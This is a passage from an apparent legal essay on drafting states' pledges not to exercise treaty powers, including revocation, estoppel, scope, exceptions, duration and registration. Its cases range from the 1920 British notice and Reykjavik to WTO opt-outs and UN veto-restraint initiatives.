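Governments gave the Commission conflicting views on revocation. South Korea wanted to forbid it without the consent of the other states concerned, while Germany thought that no abstract rule could settle the matter. Rodríguez Cedeño found very little practice on the question. He suggested, as a possible development of the law, that states whose expectations had been seriously disappointed should be able to claim reparation from a promisor that acted arbitrarily or in bad faith. Because the law is unsettled, a drafter does better to write the notice period and the grounds for withdrawal into the pledge.

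### Waiver and estoppel

A promisor that wants to keep its power must avoid waiving it by accident. Akehurst, a scholar whom Rodríguez Cedeño quotes, wrote that a later treaty can revive waived rights, but a promisor cannot count on the other parties to agree to one. Courts are reluctant to infer a waiver from vague language, but a drafter can remove the doubt by stating that the right continues to exist, as Britain did in its 1930 agreement with Germany.

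Estoppel also protects a beneficiary, by holding a state to a statement on which the beneficiary has relied, even if the state never intended to create an obligation. The beneficiary must show that the state made a clear representation to it, and that it relied on this to its own detriment or to the state's advantage. In the Temple of Preah Vihear case of 1962, the Court held Thailand to a frontier map that it had accepted for decades without protest, while first France and then Cambodia relied on its acceptance.

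Bolivia's estoppel argument failed because Chile had only represented that it was willing to negotiate, and Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position as a result. Bolivia also invoked "legitimate expectations", which arbitrators apply in disputes between foreign investors and governments, but the Court found no such general rule between states. A beneficiary should therefore keep a record of its reliance. It can write back to the promisor, explain how it understands the pledge, and describe the investment it is about to make on that basis.

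### Applying the principles to the British wording of 1920

There is some basis for applying the Commission's principles to the British notice, even though the Commission wrote them 86 years later. Ihlen gave his answer only fifteen months before the notice, and the Permanent Court considered that answer binding "beyond all dispute".

The promise was clearly public, because Britain printed it, told the German government and explained it in Parliament. Chamberlain's authority to bind Britain is a little harder to establish, because he was a finance minister and his office alone did not empower him to do so. But he was announcing a government decision on a financial matter, and Britain had told Germany of it directly.

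The difficult question is whether Britain intended to bind itself. It said that it did "not intend to exercise" its rights, which could describe only its current policy. Chamberlain's remark that the government had "merely declared" what it would not do also suggests this reading. But the French statements of 1974 described intentions too, and the Court found a commitment in them. The British notice concerned a named right and a defined class of property. It was meant to persuade owners to bring money to London, which they would do only if they could rely on the notice. Chamberlain himself called it a pledge in a March 1921 speech, which a tribunal could read together with the notice.

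Britain's best counter-argument, drawn from the Frontier Dispute, would be that it could have put the paragraph 18 promise in the formal agreement about older property that it signed with Germany two months after the notice. Because it did not, a tribunal might treat the difference in form as deliberate. The notice probably did bind Britain, because it had a specific addressee and its purpose depended on reliance, but the question is close. Replacing "do not intend to exercise" with "undertake not to exercise" would have removed most of the doubt.

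A narrow reading would then limit the promise to the property Chamberlain described and exclude the 1921 levy. Britain would also get the benefit of the doubt about the starting date.

The notice had no end date, and owners had presumably brought money to London because of it. Germany's default could not count as an unforeseen change, since Britain had made the pledge to cover that event. Cancelling the pledge in March 1921 and seizing the balances the next morning would therefore have been arbitrary. Britain might have been able to withdraw protection from future deposits after reasonable notice, giving existing owners time to remove their money.

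A German depositor could not have brought an international claim himself. Germany would have had to bring it for him, and the Permanent Court of International Justice did not open until 1922.

### Whether a binding form matters without a court

Egypt's declaration on the Suez Canal dealt with several of these problems at once. Egypt had nationalised the canal company in July 1956, and Britain, France and Israel had invaded that autumn. On 24 April 1957 Egypt promised to respect the Constantinople Convention of 1888 and keep the canal open to all nations. It wrote that the declaration, "with the obligations therein, constitutes an international instrument", whereas judges had to infer an obligation from France's statements of 1974. Egypt also registered the text with the United Nations and, in July 1957, accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court over certain disputes about the convention.

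Even this form did not satisfy everyone. According to Rodríguez Cedeño, France told the Security Council that Egypt could amend or annul the declaration unilaterally, just as it had issued it. The UN Secretary-General also said that registration did not make the declaration irrevocable. Members of the canal users' association kept using the canal but avoided the question of whether the declaration was valid. Egypt never modified the text, but neither registration nor the Court's jurisdiction secured passage for Israeli ships, the ones Egypt most wanted to keep out. They could not use the canal until the peace treaty of 1979.

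A sceptic could conclude that a binding form adds nothing unless a court has jurisdiction, and perhaps not much even then. Rodríguez Cedeño concedes that no body has general authority to settle disputes about unilateral acts. France's conduct also supports the sceptic. It tested nuclear weapons in defiance of the Court's interim order, then kept its own promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, probably because it could now test underground. Its interests explain both choices better than the law does. Because France had withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974, New Zealand had to try to reopen the old case in 1995.

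If a state breaks a legally binding pledge, the injured state may, within limits, suspend obligations that it owes the other state, such as landing rights for its airlines. These countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach of a legal obligation, so if the pledge was merely political, suspending the landing rights would itself be a breach. The right to take countermeasures is useful to a beneficiary strong enough to retaliate, but much less useful to a weak one.

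A court with jurisdiction over another matter can also consider a pledge. The Permanent Court considered Ihlen's answer in a case about sovereignty over territory, and a WTO panel gave weight to official American assurances in the dispute over Section 301, a US trade law. If the treaty that contains the power already has a tribunal, the beneficiary may be able to raise the pledge there. Otherwise the parties can add an arbitration clause to an exchange of notes or a separate treaty. If the promisor insists that its word is binding but refuses such a clause, the beneficiary has reason to ask for some other security.

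## Writing the scope, the exceptions and the duration

A pledge, whatever its legal form, protects the beneficiary only against the acts it describes, and a tribunal will resolve most doubts about the description in the promisor's favour. The drafter therefore has to decide which act the promisor gives up, whether the pledge also covers substitutes for that act, what exceptions there are and who decides whether they apply, how long the pledge lasts, and how much notice the promisor must give before it ends.

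### Describing the excluded act

When Congress authorised war with Spain over Cuba in 1898, it disclaimed any intention to rule the island except to pacify it. American troops stayed after the war, and in 1901 Congress set the terms for their withdrawal in the Platt Amendment, part of an army spending act. According to the State Department's *The United States, Cuba, and the Platt Amendment, 1901*, Elihu Root, the secretary of war, wrote most of the amendment, and Cuba had to accept its eight conditions before the troops would leave.

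The third condition allowed the United States to intervene in Cuba but did not require it to. Cuba consented that the United States "may exercise the right to intervene" to preserve Cuban independence or to maintain "a government adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". A Cuban convention had adopted a constitution without these terms in February 1901, but it was still in session to settle relations with the United States. To remove any doubts in the convention about the third condition, Root sent a despatch on 3 April 1901 to General Leonard Wood, the military governor. He wrote that intervention was "not synonymous with intermeddling or interference with the affairs of the Cuban government" and meant formal action by the American government on "just and substantial grounds". *The Origin and Purpose of the Platt Amendment*, a 1914 editorial in the *American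 Journal of International Law*, reprints the despatch and treats the arrangement as a guarantee of Cuban sovereignty.

The United States intervened in Cuba in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920, according to the National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)*. The 1906 intervention put Cuba under an American governor until 1909.

Root's assurance restrained so little mainly because it did not rule out any particular act. It contrasted intervention with meddling, then repeated the purposes in the third condition almost word for word. A president who wanted to land marines only had to act formally and believe that he had a good reason. Whether Cuba's government was "adequate" was a matter of judgment, and Washington made that judgment. It would be hard to prove that any of the four interventions broke the assurance.

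The assurance was also weak in form. Root stated "the view of the President" in a message to an American general, who had it passed to a committee of the convention. Neither the Cuban constitution nor the treaty of 1903 repeated it, though both contained the amendment in full. The convention first tried to accept the amendment with its own interpretations attached. According to a 1901 newspaper report held by Utah Digital Newspapers, the cabinet rejected this because Root thought the additions went beyond a fair reading. The convention then adopted the unaltered text on 12 June. When a promisor gives an assurance freely but refuses to include the beneficiary's understanding of it in the binding document, the beneficiary should suspect that the two sides understand it differently.

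Better wording might not have kept the marines out, since Cuba had no way to penalize the United States for intervening. But a promise not to land troops without the consent of Cuba's congress would at least have made a breach obvious. In 1934 the two countries ended the right to intervene as part of Franklin Roosevelt's Good Neighbor policy, and the United States kept only its lease on Guantánamo Bay.

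A drafter can test a description of a prohibited act by asking whether two lawyers on opposite sides, shown the same evidence, would have to agree that the act had happened. "Landing troops", "appointing a governor" and "taking over a customs house" pass this test. "Intermeddling" fails because the lawyers would argue about motive.

### Substitute measures

A list of named acts is clear, but a promisor can choose an act that is not on it. Britain did this in 1921, when it left German bank balances alone but put a levy on German goods. The same problem helped end the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on a non-exercise pledge but could not agree on what it still allowed.

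The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Reagan wanted to develop such defences, some of them in space, under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reported after the talks that the American and Soviet governments had long disagreed about how much testing the treaty permitted.

The four proposals made at the summit appear in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986). By the last afternoon, both sides' drafts contained the same promise "not to exercise their existing right of withdrawal" from the treaty for ten years. The Soviet draft also confined testing of space-based components to laboratories, while the American draft allowed any research, development and testing that the treaty permitted.

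Gorbachev objected that the American wording would let one side read the treaty as it pleased, test where it liked and still claim to be complying. The United States could then have gained much of the benefit of withdrawing while remaining in the treaty. Reagan replied that the text already contained everything Gorbachev had asked for and that they were losing a historic agreement over one word. According to the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), each man also said that he could not win support for the other's version at home. Reagan's critics had predicted, before he left for Iceland, that he would agree not to withdraw for a long period. Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let SDI into space. They parted without agreeing on a pledge, and so also lost a plan to eliminate their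 strategic missiles within ten years.

Gorbachev was right about the drafting, since a promise to stay in a treaty means little if the promisor alone decides what the treaty forbids. But Reagan did not accept that the treaty confined testing to laboratories, so to him the extra words were a new restriction. Promisors often see a clause on substitutes as a second concession and expect something in return.

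A drafter can cover substitutes by listing the foreseeable ones, as the Soviet draft did, or by forbidding any measure "with equivalent effect". The second wording also covers unforeseen substitutes, but a tribunal may read such a vague phrase narrowly. A promise not to treat the beneficiary's property or trade worse than anyone else's is often clearer. Anyone can check compliance against the statute book, and such a promise would have covered the levy of 1921, which applied only to German goods. It would not have worked at Reykjavik, where there was no third state's treatment to compare.

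### A security exception in court

In 2013, Timor-Leste was in arbitration with Australia over a treaty on the resources of the Timor Sea. On 3 December, officers of ASIO, the Australian security intelligence agency, searched the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's legal advisers and took documents and data, some about the arbitration. Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice for provisional measures, binding orders that protect a party's rights until the Court decides the case.

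Australia responded with promises, the fullest of which was a written undertaking by the Attorney-General on 21 January 2014. The International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014) quotes it at length. He promised that, until final judgment or a further order, he would not read the seized material himself, and no part of the government would receive it for any purpose connected with the Timor Sea, the arbitration or the case before the Court. The government would also not use it for "any purpose other than national security purposes", which included possible prosecutions.

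The Court accepted much of this. Australia's representative had said that the Attorney-General could bind the country in international law, and the judges saw no reason to think that Australia would break its word. They held that a state that makes such a commitment is presumed to act in good faith.

The Court ordered measures anyway, because Australia's undertaking significantly reduced the risk to Timor-Leste but did not remove it. Australia could have kept its promise and still harmed Timor-Leste. Officials working on a security matter might open the documents and the contents might spread to others, after which nobody could make the information secret again. The promise to keep the material sealed also lasted only until the Court ruled on the request.

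The Court voted twelve to four to order Australia to ensure that nobody used the contents to Timor-Leste's disadvantage before the case ended, and to keep everything sealed. It voted fifteen to one to forbid interference with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers, which the undertaking had not covered. None of the three orders had a security exception. The Australian government nonetheless called the decision a good outcome and said it would comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014).

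Australia's exception was unusually wide in this setting because it allowed the use for which ASIO had taken the documents. The Attorney-General had issued the search warrants on the ground that the documents contained national security intelligence. He promised to tell the Court before reading the material himself, but ASIO did not have to tell anyone before opening it. An exception that named the officials who could open a document, and required notice to the Court each time, would have been much less worrying. It might still not have satisfied the judges, because they feared a leak that no later remedy could repair. When the harm is irreversible, an exception should allow only steps that the promisor can undo.

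Ecuador fared better before the International Court of Justice in 2024, after its police had forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito. It assured the Court that it would protect the embassy's premises, property and archives and let Mexico clear them. In *Embassy of Mexico in Quito (Mexico v. Ecuador)* (2024), the Court found these assurances binding and "formulated in an unconditional manner", and ordered no measures. Ecuador had also defined their scope by reference to Article 45(a) of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, telling the judges that the two covered "precisely the same ground", according to the Court's summary (International Court of Justice, 2024).

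Referring to an existing article is useful because it gives the pledge a definition that lawyers already know. But Ecuador could make its pledge unconditional because the article already obliged it to protect the embassy, so it gave up no power that it was free to use. Australia wanted to keep using something that it claimed a right to use, which is the usual position of a state making a non-exercise pledge.

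### Who decides that an exception applies

An emergency exception depends heavily on who may declare an emergency. The United States and Panama gave overlapping answers in the papers that accompanied the Panama Canal treaties of 1977.

One treaty handed the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. The other, the Neutrality Treaty, committed both countries to keeping the canal permanently neutral and gave Panama alone the right to keep military forces in its territory after the handover. According to Country Studies, General Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, admitted at the signing that not all Panamanians approved of the text. Some Americans wanted a clearer right to defend the canal.

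Under the *Joint Statement of Understanding* (Carter, 1977), which the two leaders issued on 14 October 1977, each country could act against a threat to the canal, but this was not "a right of intervention of the United States in the internal affairs of Panama". American action would never be directed against Panama's territorial integrity or political independence.

The Senate wrote that statement into the treaty in March 1978. In the same resolution it added a condition proposed by Senator Dennis DeConcini, which it had approved by 75 votes to 23, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving the Panama Canal Treaty*. The condition let each country independently take "such steps as each deems necessary", including using military force in Panama, if the canal closed or anything interfered with its operations. A further understanding let either party defend the canal against any threat,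 "as determined by the Party taking such action". The United Nations' *Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation of the Panama Canal* (1980) prints all these additions with the treaty.

In April the Senate approved the companion treaty, this time with a disclaimer that American action under either treaty, or under the Senate's resolutions, would serve only to keep the canal open, neutral, secure and accessible, and would not imply a right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. *The Panama Canal Treaties of 1977* reproduces the disclaimer and the reply in which Panama cited the UN Charter's rule against the use of force and promised to reject any attempt to intervene. Both governments accepted the full set of texts in June.

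If canal workers had gone on strike in 2005 and closed the locks, Panama would have called the strike an internal affair and quoted the October statement. But the DeConcini condition applies "notwithstanding" any other provision of the treaty, which by then included the October statement. The April disclaimer would not have helped much either, because it limits the purpose of American action, and a president sending troops to reopen the locks could truthfully have named a permitted purpose. Panama's best argument would have been the UN Charter, whose obligations prevail over those of other treaties.

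The texts can mostly be reconciled, but in a way that favours the stronger party. The disclaimers rule out intervention for other purposes, but they leave the United States to judge both the threat and the response. Even the ban on other purposes proved weak. When the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, President George H. W. Bush's stated reasons included defending democracy in Panama as well as protecting the canal treaty.

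A drafter who has to accept several overlapping texts should at least add a sentence stating which prevails. Few governments will let an outside judge decide in advance whether their security is in danger, but they may accept a later ruling on a narrow question of fact, such as whether the canal was closed. The government that made the pledge can then act at once, but may have to reverse the measure and pay compensation if the ruling goes against it. The Allies accepted a comparable check in 1924, when they let arbitrators review a finding that Germany had defaulted.

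### Fixed, renewable and indefinite terms

Moscow had wanted a fifteen-year pledge before it settled for ten years at Reykjavik. The Los Angeles Times described the proposed change as ten years "instead of the current six months". The comparison is fair because, although the original treaty had no end date, either side could leave on six months' notice, so the other could count on it for only the next six months.

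The two sides also disagreed about what would happen after the ten years. According to the Reagan Library's *Reykjavik memorandum* (2020), Gorbachev wanted them to negotiate solutions over the following years, which would not necessarily include SDI. Under the American draft, either side could deploy missile defences unless they had agreed otherwise. Without the pledge, a state that wanted such defences would first have had to leave the treaty or get the other's consent. The American text would therefore have left Moscow less protected after 1996 than if there had been no pledge. A beneficiary should insist that, when the term ends, the power returns with all its old limits.

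The talks produced no pledge, and the exit clause stayed as it was. In December 2001 the United States gave Russia six months' notice, citing the danger of missile attack by terrorists and hostile states, and it left the treaty in June 2002. The Reykjavik pledge would not have prevented this. A ten-year promise would have expired in 1996, and a fifteen-year promise in October 2001, two months before the notice.

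A fixed term gives strong protection at first and less each year. At the start, a ten-year pledge guarantees ten years, while a pledge with no end date that allows withdrawal on three years' notice guarantees only three. After seven years the guarantees are equal, and from then on the open-ended pledge gives more. A company whose factory needs four years to recover its cost can safely open it only in the first six years of the ten-year pledge, but an open-ended pledge with four years' notice would let it do so at any time.

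The effect of a renewable term depends on whether the pledge lapses or continues when nobody acts. The WTO's moratorium on digital duties needed a fresh consensus each time, so Brazil could end it over agriculture. The short renewals of the American and Chinese export suspensions also give each side regular chances to ask for more. Promisors like a pledge that lapses unless renewed, and beneficiaries should avoid it, because inattention or deadlock can end it. A term that renews automatically unless the promisor objects in writing before a set date is safer for the beneficiary.

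A term can also end with an event. Australia's undertaking was to last until final judgment, and the Court later adjourned its hearings so that the two countries could seek a settlement. LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia* pointed out that any settlement would release Australia from the order and its undertakings. Timor-Leste therefore needed the settlement itself to determine what would happen to the documents.

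An indefinite pledge with no withdrawal terms leaves both sides relying on unsettled rules about revocation. It sounds stronger than the alternatives, but a cautious government may refuse to sign it.

### Notice before withdrawal

The right length of notice depends on how long the beneficiary needs to protect itself. A depositor can move a bank balance in days. A country that relies on its missiles to deter attack may need years to respond to a new defence against them, so the ABM Treaty's six-month notice period was short.

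A long notice period lets a promisor announce its withdrawal early in a dispute and offer to cancel the announcement in return for concessions. An initial period in which the promisor may not give notice delays this tactic, and suits a beneficiary about to make a large investment. The drafter should also state that the pledge applies in full until the notice period ends. Otherwise the promisor may argue that it can use the power as soon as it has given notice.

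### A specimen clause

Suppose a treaty allows State A to seize private property if State B defaults on a debt, and State A wants to promise not to do so. The following illustrative text does not come from an actual treaty.

> State A undertakes to State B not to use its power under Article 12 to seize property in State A, including bank balances, that belongs to nationals of State B. State A shall not subject that property, or its sale proceeds, to any freeze, charge or restriction that other foreign owners do not bear. During an armed attack by State B on State A, State A may freeze the property by written notice, but shall release it when the attack ends. An arbitrator under Article 20 shall decide any dispute about whether an attack has occurred or ended. State A retains the power and may withdraw this undertaking on five years' written notice.

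The words "undertakes to State B" create an obligation and name the state that can enforce it. The British wording of 1920, "not intend", left it unclear whether Britain was bound. "Its power under Article 12" identifies the power by its source, as Ecuador's assurances did, and "seize" names an act that anyone can observe.

"Property, including bank balances, in State A" makes clear that a debt owed by a bank counts as property. It also protects property regardless of when it arrived in State A, which avoids the confusion over dates that followed the British pledge of 1920. "Belonging to nationals of State B" covers the property of private owners but not that of State B's government.

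The second sentence restricts substitute measures by comparing State A's treatment of State B's nationals with its treatment of other foreigners. State A's courts can still freeze a fraudster's account, as they would for any foreigner, but State A cannot impose a special levy on what State B's exporters earn from goods they have sent there. The sentence includes "sale proceeds" because the British levy of 1921 applied to the price of goods rather than the goods themselves. State A could still ban new imports from State B, so a beneficiary that fears a ban would have to negotiate another sentence.

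The exception for "armed attack by State B" is narrower than one for "national security", so the pledge still applies if State B defaults on its debt, which is the situation it exists to cover. Even after an armed attack, State A "may freeze" property but not seize it, so it can undo the measure, and it "shall release" the property afterwards. The freeze takes effect "by written notice", with no waiting period, because owners with advance warning would move their money first.

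The arbitrator rules only on "whether an attack has occurred or ended". State A does not need permission to act, and the arbitrator has no say in its wider defence policy. Both points make the sentence easier for a government to accept.

The words "State A retains the power" prevent anyone from reading the pledge as a waiver. "Five years' written notice" gives owners time to sell or remove their property, and the pledge still binds State A during those years. State A could give notice in the middle of a debt crisis, but it could not seize anything for five years, and by then most owners would have taken their property elsewhere.

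## Recording the pledge with an international body

Governments sometimes lodge a pledge with an international organisation instead of giving it to one beneficiary. The organisation publishes the text, so nobody has to prove later what a minister said in private. It also lists the states that have joined, so others can see which have not. Other members can object at its regular meetings if a state goes back on its pledge, even where no court has jurisdiction. A recorded pledge is binding only if the state's words and intention make it so, as with any unilateral declaration.

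### Patents on medicines

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make a patented product without the patent holder's consent. The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, originally required goods made under such a licence to go mainly to the home market. This made it hard for countries without drug factories to import licensed medicines. On 30 August 2003, WTO members lifted the restriction so that one country could license a medicine for export and another could import it. They later made the change permanent through a treaty amendment, Article 31bis, which took effect in 2017.

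In a footnote to the 2003 decision, 23 developed countries, including the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe, gave up the new power to import. *Pandemic Fears Raise Questions About WTO Health Waiver Opt-Out* (New, 2005) lists ten more that opted out when they joined the European Union. Another eleven, including Singapore, South Korea, Mexico and Israel, said they would import only in "situations of national emergency or other circumstances of extreme urgency".

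The treaty text states that "some Members will not use the system as importing Members" and names them in a footnote. It also mentions the members that limited themselves to emergencies, but their names appear only in a statement that the chairman of the WTO's General Council read out in 2003. Singapore wanted to keep those names out of the treaty, and in 2005 it told the other members that voluntary undertakings made in good faith should not become binding obligations by being added to the text. A delegate from one of the eleven also complained that the United States had cited the group in separate talks as a reason for its members to open their services markets further. New could not confirm this with the American delegation, but the worry was reasonable, since other governments can use a public list for purposes that the listed members never agreed to.

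According to Knowledge Ecology International's *Open letter asking 37 WTO Members to declare themselves eligible to import* (2020), the United States and the European Commission had pressed richer countries to opt out. Sean Flynn, a law professor who commented on the letter, blamed the pharmaceutical industry, which presumably wanted to keep cheap copies out of its most profitable markets. The letter argued that the opt-outs also hurt poorer countries that had made no such pledge, because a factory that cannot sell to rich countries produces less and may have to charge more.

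By 2020 the list had grown to 37 WTO members, counting the EU itself and its 27 states. In April of that year, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 30 organisations and three dozen experts signed the open letter asking all 37 to opt back in. Knowledge Ecology International reports a debate about whether members that originally opted out can do this. The treaty text seems to make it easy, because a member "may notify at any time that it will use the system" and no WTO body has to approve the notification, but the footnote that names those members has no end date and no procedure for removing a name. The signatories asked governments to notify the WTO and also to use "whatever legal means are available" to revoke the opt-out, so they may have doubted that a notification would be enough. Several countries would also have had to change national laws that contained the opt-out.

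No opted-out member appears to have tested the point. In 2020 the EU's trade commissioner, Phil Hogan, told the European Parliament that the Commission would act if necessary, including on the EU's status as a non-importer. Dombrovskis (2021), answering for the Commission, wrote that the EU had extensive manufacturing capacity, particularly for vaccines, and that it "is not considering ending the opt-out at this stage".

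The opt-outs survived the pandemic, but countries gave up little by keeping them. An opted-out country could still license its own factories. It could also import generic medicines that needed no compulsory licence where they were made, as Medicines Law & Policy's *How to use the mechanism* explains. The import system itself had been little help to anyone. Kluwer Patent Blog describes it as hardly ever used, and Knowledge Ecology International (2023) records that Canada did not respond when Bolivia, which had never opted out, asked to import under it during the pandemic.

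### The COVID-19 vaccine decision of 2022

In June 2022 WTO members adopted a five-year decision on COVID-19 vaccines. It lets a developing country authorise vaccine production without the patent holder's consent and export any share of the output to other eligible countries. The negotiators' main difficulty was China, which counts as a developing country at the WTO and already made vaccines on a large scale. An earlier draft excluded developing countries that had exported more than 10 per cent of the world's doses in 2021. According to the advocacy organisation Third World Network, China's ambassador called this test unreasonable and arbitrary and warned of its effect on future negotiations. He proposed a footnote encouraging countries to opt out if they were able to.

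On 10 May 2022 China told the General Council that, if members met its objection to the export test, "we will not seek the use of flexibility provided for" in the draft. The trade reporter Kanth noted that the United States and the EU did not comment. The final text dropped the test and made every developing country eligible. In a footnote, members encouraged developing countries that could already make vaccines "to make a binding commitment not to avail themselves of this Decision". The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022) describes this provision as "largely aimed at China".

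Under the footnote to the WTO decision, countries can make such commitments through statements to the General Council, including "those made at the General Council meeting on 10 May 2022". The Council for TRIPS, the WTO's committee on intellectual property, must record the commitments, and the WTO must publish a compiled list on its website. China clearly made one of the May statements. The plural "those" allows for statements by other countries, but none is as well documented.

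This wording avoids the kind of doubt there was about whether the French statements on nuclear tests were binding. China's remark was conditional and did not use the language of obligation. But China joined the consensus on the footnote that classes the remark as a binding commitment, so it could hardly argue later that it had only been describing its policy.

China gave up little, since it was already a large vaccine producer. In return it avoided a rule that would have treated it differently from other developing countries. There is no sign that it has broken the pledge. Knowledge Ecology International's 2023 summary of how developing countries used patent exceptions during the pandemic lists only five, all in Latin America.

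### Special treatment for developing countries

China's status came up again in 2025. WTO agreements give developing countries "special and differential treatment", such as longer deadlines, lighter obligations and help building up their administration. No agreement defines a developing country, so each member declares its own status (Lenk, *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*). In 2019 the United States proposed barring several categories of members from claiming special treatment in future agreements. Members did not adopt the proposal, but Brazil and South Korea said that year they would forgo such treatment in future negotiations.

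Premier Li Qiang announced China's pledge on 23 September 2025, at a meeting held alongside the UN General Assembly. China would not seek new special treatment "in current and future negotiations", according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025). The next day China circulated a position paper at the WTO. Third World Network quotes China's clarification that the decision "does not affect the rights" China has under existing WTO agreements. China added that it would keep defending other developing countries' right to ask for special treatment.

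Only the existing rights are a permissive power in the full sense. If an agreement in force gives developing countries a longer deadline, China can use it without asking anyone. In a negotiation, China can only request a longer deadline, and other members can refuse because a new agreement needs their consent. China therefore promised not to request what other members could already deny it, and kept the existing rights, which it can use without their consent.

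Lenk writes that China will no longer be able to demand less stringent obligations in new agreements. This slightly overstates the legal position, since China could still make the demand, but any member could now respond by citing China's own paper. At the General Council in October, the British delegation welcomed "China's commitment to no longer seek" special treatment, according to the UK government's *WTO General Council October 2025* (2025). China had called it a decision, which is a weaker word than "commitment". It helps a beneficiary to put the stronger word on record early, while the promisor is enjoying the credit for its pledge and is unlikely to object.

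Some objections come from states in the same position as the one making the pledge. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Commentary on WTO Reform Facilitator Report 9 July 2025* (2025) that references to "voluntary opt-outs" in the WTO's reform talks could weaken the legal basis of special treatment. Once China has opted out, India or Indonesia may find it harder to refuse to do the same. Singapore and its partners had a similar fear in 2005.

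The pledge has not been tested much so far. The WTO's Yaoundé conference of March 2026 ended without significant deals, so China has probably had few chances to claim easier terms that it wanted.

### Restraint in using the veto

The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) veto a substantive resolution by voting against it. All five would have to ratify any amendment that removed this power, so reformers have asked them to promise restraint instead. In 2001 an international commission proposed that they not veto military action to protect civilians unless their "vital state interests" were involved.

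Two broader texts appeared in 2015. France and Mexico drafted one of them, a political declaration whose signatories support "a collective and voluntary agreement among the permanent members" to refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The declaration falls short of a pledge because its signatories endorse an agreement that the five permanent members have not made. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, counted 107 supporters in March 2026. Eleven African states later brought the total to 118, according to Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto*. France is the only permanent member to support the declaration.

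The second text is a code of conduct drafted by the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) Group, made up of states without permanent seats. ACT Group's *Explanatory Note on a Code of Conduct* (2015) presented it as support for the French effort. The code contains an actual promise, quoted in Nuhanovic Foundation's *Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action against genocide*, "not to vote against a credible draft resolution" on timely and decisive action to end or prevent genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The promise covers elected members of the Council as well as permanent ones. ACT Group's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct* (2024) had 130 names in January 2024. Two years later, Security Council Report counted 130 member states, plus the Holy See and Palestine, so support has hardly grown. France and Britain are the only permanent members on the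 list.

Britain made its support conditional on the word "credible", according to a UN official whom Security Council Report interviewed. The code does not specify who decides whether a draft is credible, so a supporter that wanted to vote against one could deny that it was credible. France has considered letting the Secretary-General identify mass atrocities, on his own initiative or at the request of the UN's human rights chief or of fifty states, but the French–Mexican declaration does not include this. The code also covers only votes. A permanent member can threaten a veto in private until the sponsors drop their draft, and the threat will not appear in the voting record.

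Permanent members cast 51 vetoes between the start of 2015 and the end of 2025, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. Russia vetoed all 14 of the drafts on the civil war in Syria that failed from 2015 to 2024. The United States blocked drafts on Gaza, and Russia blocked one on Sudan. More vetoes followed in 2026, including vetoes of drafts on ending the war that American and Israeli strikes on Iran had set off in February, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have extended the work of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran by a year, although 11 of the 15 members voted in favour, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The code would probably not have covered a draft on sanctions monitoring,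 and China, Russia and the United States had not joined either initiative anyway.

France and Britain cast none of these vetoes, but both had last used the veto on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of its invasion of Panama. France had gone more than 25 years without a veto before it launched its initiative. Many of the earlier French and British vetoes shielded South Africa from the Council, and Britain cast others over Southern Rhodesia, but both disputes ended long ago. Even without the 2015 pledge, France would most likely have cast no vetoes since then. A draft resolution about atrocities by a French ally or by French troops would be a real test of the pledge.

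In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted a procedure that does not depend on promises. It now meets within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. It debated the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, the tenth working day. A state that casts a veto does not have to explain itself, but every state that had cast one by March 2026, when Security Council Report published its study, chose to speak. France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored the procedure, which Security Council Report considers a small sacrifice for France and Britain. The debates give other states a regular chance to object, but the publicity has done little to restrain states with a strong reason to use the veto. In 2024 vetoes defeated seven drafts, the most since 1986.

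Members of an institution can publicly stop observing even a binding duty. The UN Charter forbids a Security Council member to vote on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. Members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar counted 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960.

### Promising what a state would not have done anyway

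States join these lists voluntarily, and most readily when the promise requires little of them. Of the 130 countries that support the code of conduct, 128 have no veto. The number of supporters is better evidence of how many governments dislike vetoes than of how many the code has prevented.

A state usually keeps the part of a power that it expects to want. The eleven emergency-only importers kept the right to import in an emergency, China kept its existing rights, and Britain got the word "credible". A beneficiary can often learn more about a state's plans from these exceptions than from its promise.

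A promise that was easy to make can still be worth having if whoever made it later wants the power back. The patent opt-outs came closest to this. In 2003 few rich countries expected to need medicines made under another country's compulsory licence, but in the spring of 2020 the economist Joseph Stiglitz and many lawyers thought these countries might need them. The EU stayed on the list, but its own factories explain that decision better than the pledge does. Iceland and New Zealand, which have much smaller drug industries, apparently stayed on it too. That is slightly better evidence that the pledge had some effect, although both could still buy vaccines from the patent holders.

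Before relying on a state's name on such a list, a beneficiary should ask when that state last used the power and what would make it want to do so again. It should also ask the state to promise specifically not to use the power then. If the state refuses, the beneficiary knows it can't rely on the pledge in that situation.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

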